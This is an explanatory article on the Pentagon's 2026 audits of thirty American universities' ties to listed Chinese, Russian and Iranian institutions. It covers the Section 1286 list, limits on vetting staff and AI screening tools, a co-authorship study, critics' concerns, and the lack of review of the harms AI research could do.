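In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered thirty American universities to audit their ties with foreign institutions that it considers a security risk. In October it announced that all thirty had dealt with those ties, through more than 80 "termination-related actions". The published terms covered who might obtain sensitive research, but did not require universities to assess what harm the research itself could do.

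### Two people and 27,000 awards

Since June 2023, the Pentagon has required a review of foreign ties for every fundamental research project it selects for an award, according to the Department of Defense's *Science and Technology (S&T) Program Protection Maintaining Technology Advantage (MTA)*. Congress told the department's inspector general to evaluate how well such protections worked, and the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* scheduled the evaluation to begin in May 2024.

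The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) was a classified report dated 14 May 2025, and the office later released a redacted copy. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reported that the inspector general had found a staff of two too small to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries, chiefly China. Each person would have had to vet more than 50 awards every working day to finish in a year. Requiring researchers to disclose their foreign ties is of limited use if nobody has time to check the disclosures.

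In April 2026 Sternstein reported that the Pentagon would use software to screen the academics it funds, including AI researchers. Experts warned that such tools could misread when a partnership took place and what it involved. For example, a program that only matched names against a blacklist would flag both a professor who wrote one paper with a colleague at a university in Harbin in 2016 and has had no contact since, and a professor who secretly draws a salary from that university. The second case is far more serious. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for security clearances, told Sternstein that automated tools are "extremely useful" for finding patterns in large datasets but that human analysts must assess context and intent.

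Even a fairly accurate tool could produce mostly false alarms. If 1% of the 27,000 awards involved a serious hidden tie, and the software caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, it would flag about 1,580 awards, only about 240 of them correctly. These rates are invented because there seem to be no public figures for the Pentagon's tools. But they show why software does not remove the need for more staff, since somebody would still have to investigate all 1,580 awards.

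### What the Section 1286 list forbids

The list takes its name from a section of the defense act for fiscal year 2019. The Department of War published the latest update in July 2026. It lists 130 academic and research institutions in China, Russia and Iran, most of them Chinese.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes all of the Seven Sons, dozens of military academies, several defense key laboratories and large civilian universities such as Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. The only part of Tsinghua University it includes is the Center for International Security and Strategy, a policy institute that has held talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington. It omits Tongji University, a partner in the unmanned-systems laboratory, and East China Normal University, which has AI contracts with the Chinese military. An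 American professor could therefore avoid every listed institution and still work with a group that does military AI research.

Pentagon grants and contracts may not fund joint fundamental research with listed institutions or the use of those institutions' equipment. Researchers must also disclose any affiliation with these institutions and any activity connected with foreign talent recruitment programs, which the Pentagon lists separately.

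The list's introduction does not define how much contact counts as collaboration. *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by the Association of American Universities, describes the ban as applying when an individual receives support from a listed institution. That seems narrower than the Pentagon's wording, under which an unpaid joint project would also count.

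| Contact | How the Pentagon treats it |
|---|---|
| Joint research with a listed institution, paid for by the Pentagon | Prohibited, unless a senior official grants a waiver |
| Using a listed institution's equipment in Pentagon-funded research | Prohibited, with the same exception |
| Working with a person affiliated with a listed institution | A "compliance risk" that may affect eligibility for funding |
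| Writing a paper with a scientist based in China | Not enough by itself to deny an award |
| A student exchange or other tie without Pentagon research money | Not mentioned in the ban, but the 2026 audits covered academic and financial ties |

The Section 1286 list is only one of the blacklists that affect grant applicants. According to Hogan Lovells, the Pentagon's 2025 table for judging proposals referred to four lists of restricted organizations, and the 2026 version added significantly more.

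### The order and its results

The Pentagon announced the audits on 17 August 2026 and gave the universities until the end of the month. They had to review their academic, financial and research links with listed institutions and with organizations connected to rebranded Confucius Institutes, the Chinese-backed language and culture centers that many American campuses once hosted. They also had to assess the exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research and end problematic partnerships. The Pentagon made compliance a condition of eligibility for future federal research funding, not just Pentagon grants. Physics World reported that losing money from DARPA and other military research offices could close entire research groups or departments.

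In its announcement, the Pentagon did not name the thirty universities or explain how it chose them. *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities of concern'* (Harper, 2026) gives the full list, which ranges from Harvard, MIT, Duke and Johns Hopkins to Drake University in Iowa and Northeastern State University in Oklahoma. Each university audited itself and sent its findings to the Pentagon. The announcement mentioned no outside check on these findings.

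On 19 October the Pentagon declared that all thirty universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships they had identified with listed institutions. It praised seven for doing more than required: Oklahoma State, Penn State, North Carolina at Chapel Hill, South Carolina, Southern California, Texas at Austin and Virginia Tech. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had gone "30-for-30", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026).

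The figure of more than 80 is hard to interpret. *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the Select Committee on the CCP, the House committee that investigates competition with China, described it as the termination of more than 80 collaborations. The Pentagon's phrase, "termination-related actions", is looser. A university that ended one partnership by canceling an exchange agreement, a joint laboratory and a visiting post might have counted one action or three. Some of the actions were precautionary and involved institutions that are not on the list. The Pentagon did not say how many of the actions concerned AI, how many involved its own money or how many ended work that was still active.

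Harper found no sign in the October announcement that any of the thirty universities would lose funding. Michael warned that "our work will continue", and the Pentagon promised to keep assessing universities with links to listed institutions. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a second round of audits or of a university losing funding because of the first.

Congress has been moving in the same direction. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 extended the funding ban. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment to the next defense bill. The amendment would draw on the Section 1286 list and several other federal blacklists. It is unclear whether it has survived.

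### The evidence behind the campaign

The most detailed case for stricter rules is the February 2026 study by Stoff and colleagues. They searched a database of scientific publications for papers published between January 2019 and July 2025 that had at least one author at an American institution and at least one at a Chinese defense laboratory. They excluded papers with more than 15 authors because they assumed that people in such large groups may have had little contact with each other. They found 1,793 papers involving 45 laboratories. Of these papers, 313 credited American federal funding.

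Stoff and colleagues then looked up the grants in a public database of federal spending and found that they totaled $943.5 million. The National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic science, provided about 72% of this, and the Pentagon provided about 10%, or $95.8 million.

The $943.5 million is the combined size of the grants that the papers acknowledged, and much of that money may have paid for other work. If a $3 million grant supported twenty papers and only one had an author at a defense laboratory, the whole $3 million would count. Stoff and colleagues stress that their total is too low, because some authors don't acknowledge their funding and the amounts of ten grants were unavailable. The total may understate the grants connected with these collaborations, but the amount spent on the joint research could still be far smaller than $943.5 million.

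Three laboratories that specialize in materials for aerospace, including hypersonic weapons, account for about a third of the papers. AI is among the other fields, but there is no separate total for it. A few people can also have a large effect on the counts. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville, had the most papers (88), and most of its collaborations were between one senior professor and a group at Central South University in China.

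Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but not what each side gained. Stoff and colleagues call it a crude measure, and they do not accuse any American institution of breaking the law. All the papers came out before the ban took effect in fiscal year 2026. They expected joint papers to fall after years of government warnings, but their stronger finding is that the count dropped only modestly in 2024 and was on course to be about the same in 2025. Some of those papers may have reported work from years earlier, so the full effect of the warnings may not have shown yet.

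The study's examples show why the subject of a joint paper can be misleading. Some American researchers were working on radar for cars while their Chinese partners were studying how to jam and deceive radar, and both groups could learn from the same paper.

The Pentagon does not seem to have picked the thirty universities from this study. Of the 15 universities with the most joint papers, it audited only Delaware, Penn State, Berkeley and MIT. It did not audit Tennessee. The Pentagon has not published its reasons, but it may have had other information, such as classified intelligence or researchers' disclosures.

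The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *The Global Footprint of China's Defense Labs* catalogues 131 contacts between China's defense laboratories and foreign institutions, from visits and conferences to long-term research partnerships. The author came across them while compiling the institute's guide to the laboratories, so they are examples rather than a systematic count. They involve Europe, Australia and Japan as well as the United States. The institute considers all such contact at least problematic, a judgment based more on the laboratories' purpose than on evidence that each contact contributed to a weapon.

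The third source, the House committee's earlier report on Pentagon-funded research, *Fox in the Henhouse*, is not fully independent of the first, the February study. The Washington Times (2025) reported that software from L. J. Eads had traced the links between university research and the Chinese military. Eads also wrote the February study with two others.

### The critics and the Pentagon's reply

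Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the order implied wrongdoing without evidence. She told Hollingsworth (2026), in *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*, that her organization had helped the first Trump administration develop the list and that most of its members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She also worried that universities would be held liable for partnerships that predated the list. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) read the order as concerned with active ties, which should reduce that risk.

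The October results partly answer Spreitzer's first objection, since the universities did find links to end. But without a breakdown of those links, outsiders can't tell whether the universities found secret sharing of military technology or dormant exchange agreements.

Researchers of Chinese origin have particular reason to worry about errors. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. Some academics told Sternstein they feared that careless use of AI could repeat this. A scientist who grew up in China is more likely than most to have a former teacher or classmate at a listed university, so a tool that counts such connections would flag these scientists more often even if ethnicity were not a factor. A wrong flag could delay a grant and the student pay it funds long before anyone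 corrected the mistake.

*Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) quotes experts who warned of a "steady erosion" of research ties that harms both countries. Universities cut links as a precaution with institutions that are not on the list, which is some evidence that the erosion goes beyond what the law requires. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary for science and technology, praised the seven universities for not "settling for minimum compliance". Other universities will have noticed that the Pentagon praises caution and gives them no credit for keeping a lawful partnership.

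Research on AI safety could suffer too. An American group and a Chinese group might both want to know why image-recognition software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, and each could catch errors the other missed. If the Chinese group worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Pentagon money could not support the joint research without a waiver. The two groups could still read each other's papers, and a civilian funder might pay for the project. But a university that wants to keep its Pentagon grants may discourage the project anyway.

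The Pentagon says it is protecting taxpayer-funded research from theft and from use by adversaries. The National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025) reports that a Pentagon official told a workshop on research security that the department encourages international collaboration and considers how its security policies affect research. The disclosure rules fit that account, since they let officials judge each case. A two-week deadline backed by a threat to all federal research funding fits it less well, because a university's safest response is to end any doubtful foreign tie.

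There is a good case for the core of the ban. A Chinese defense laboratory exists to help the Chinese military, so the Pentagon has little reason to pay for research shared with one. The case is weaker for a whole university such as Fudan, because listing it covers historians and cancer researchers as well as anyone who works on weapons.

### What the audits left out

The August order came closest to addressing the content of research in its instruction to assess the exposure of "sensitive or export-controlled research". To do that, a university has to identify which of its projects have military value and determine whether a foreign partner could gain access to them. The order did not cover whether a project could misidentify civilians, whether an operator could stop it, or who had reviewed those risks.

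*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the ethics of "what the research is enabling" as urgent as security, and pointed to Pentagon-funded work with organizations involved in human rights abuses or mass surveillance in China. This concern is about harm to people outside the research, but it depends on who the partner is. The committee's objection would not apply if an American team built the same surveillance software without a Chinese partner.

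The Pentagon seems to have no comparable check on the hazards of AI research at universities. A rule requiring one would have a precedent. In 2012 the federal government began requiring agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens to see whether the results could be misused.

The audits also show how quickly universities will examine their own research when funding depends on it. The Pentagon could similarly ask universities to list the AI projects it funds that select targets, track people or find exploitable software flaws, and to name whoever reviewed each one for possible harm. Universities could probably compile that in two weeks. Judging the projects would take much longer, because reviewers have no list of dangerous uses of an algorithm comparable to the list of 130 institutions they can use to check partners.
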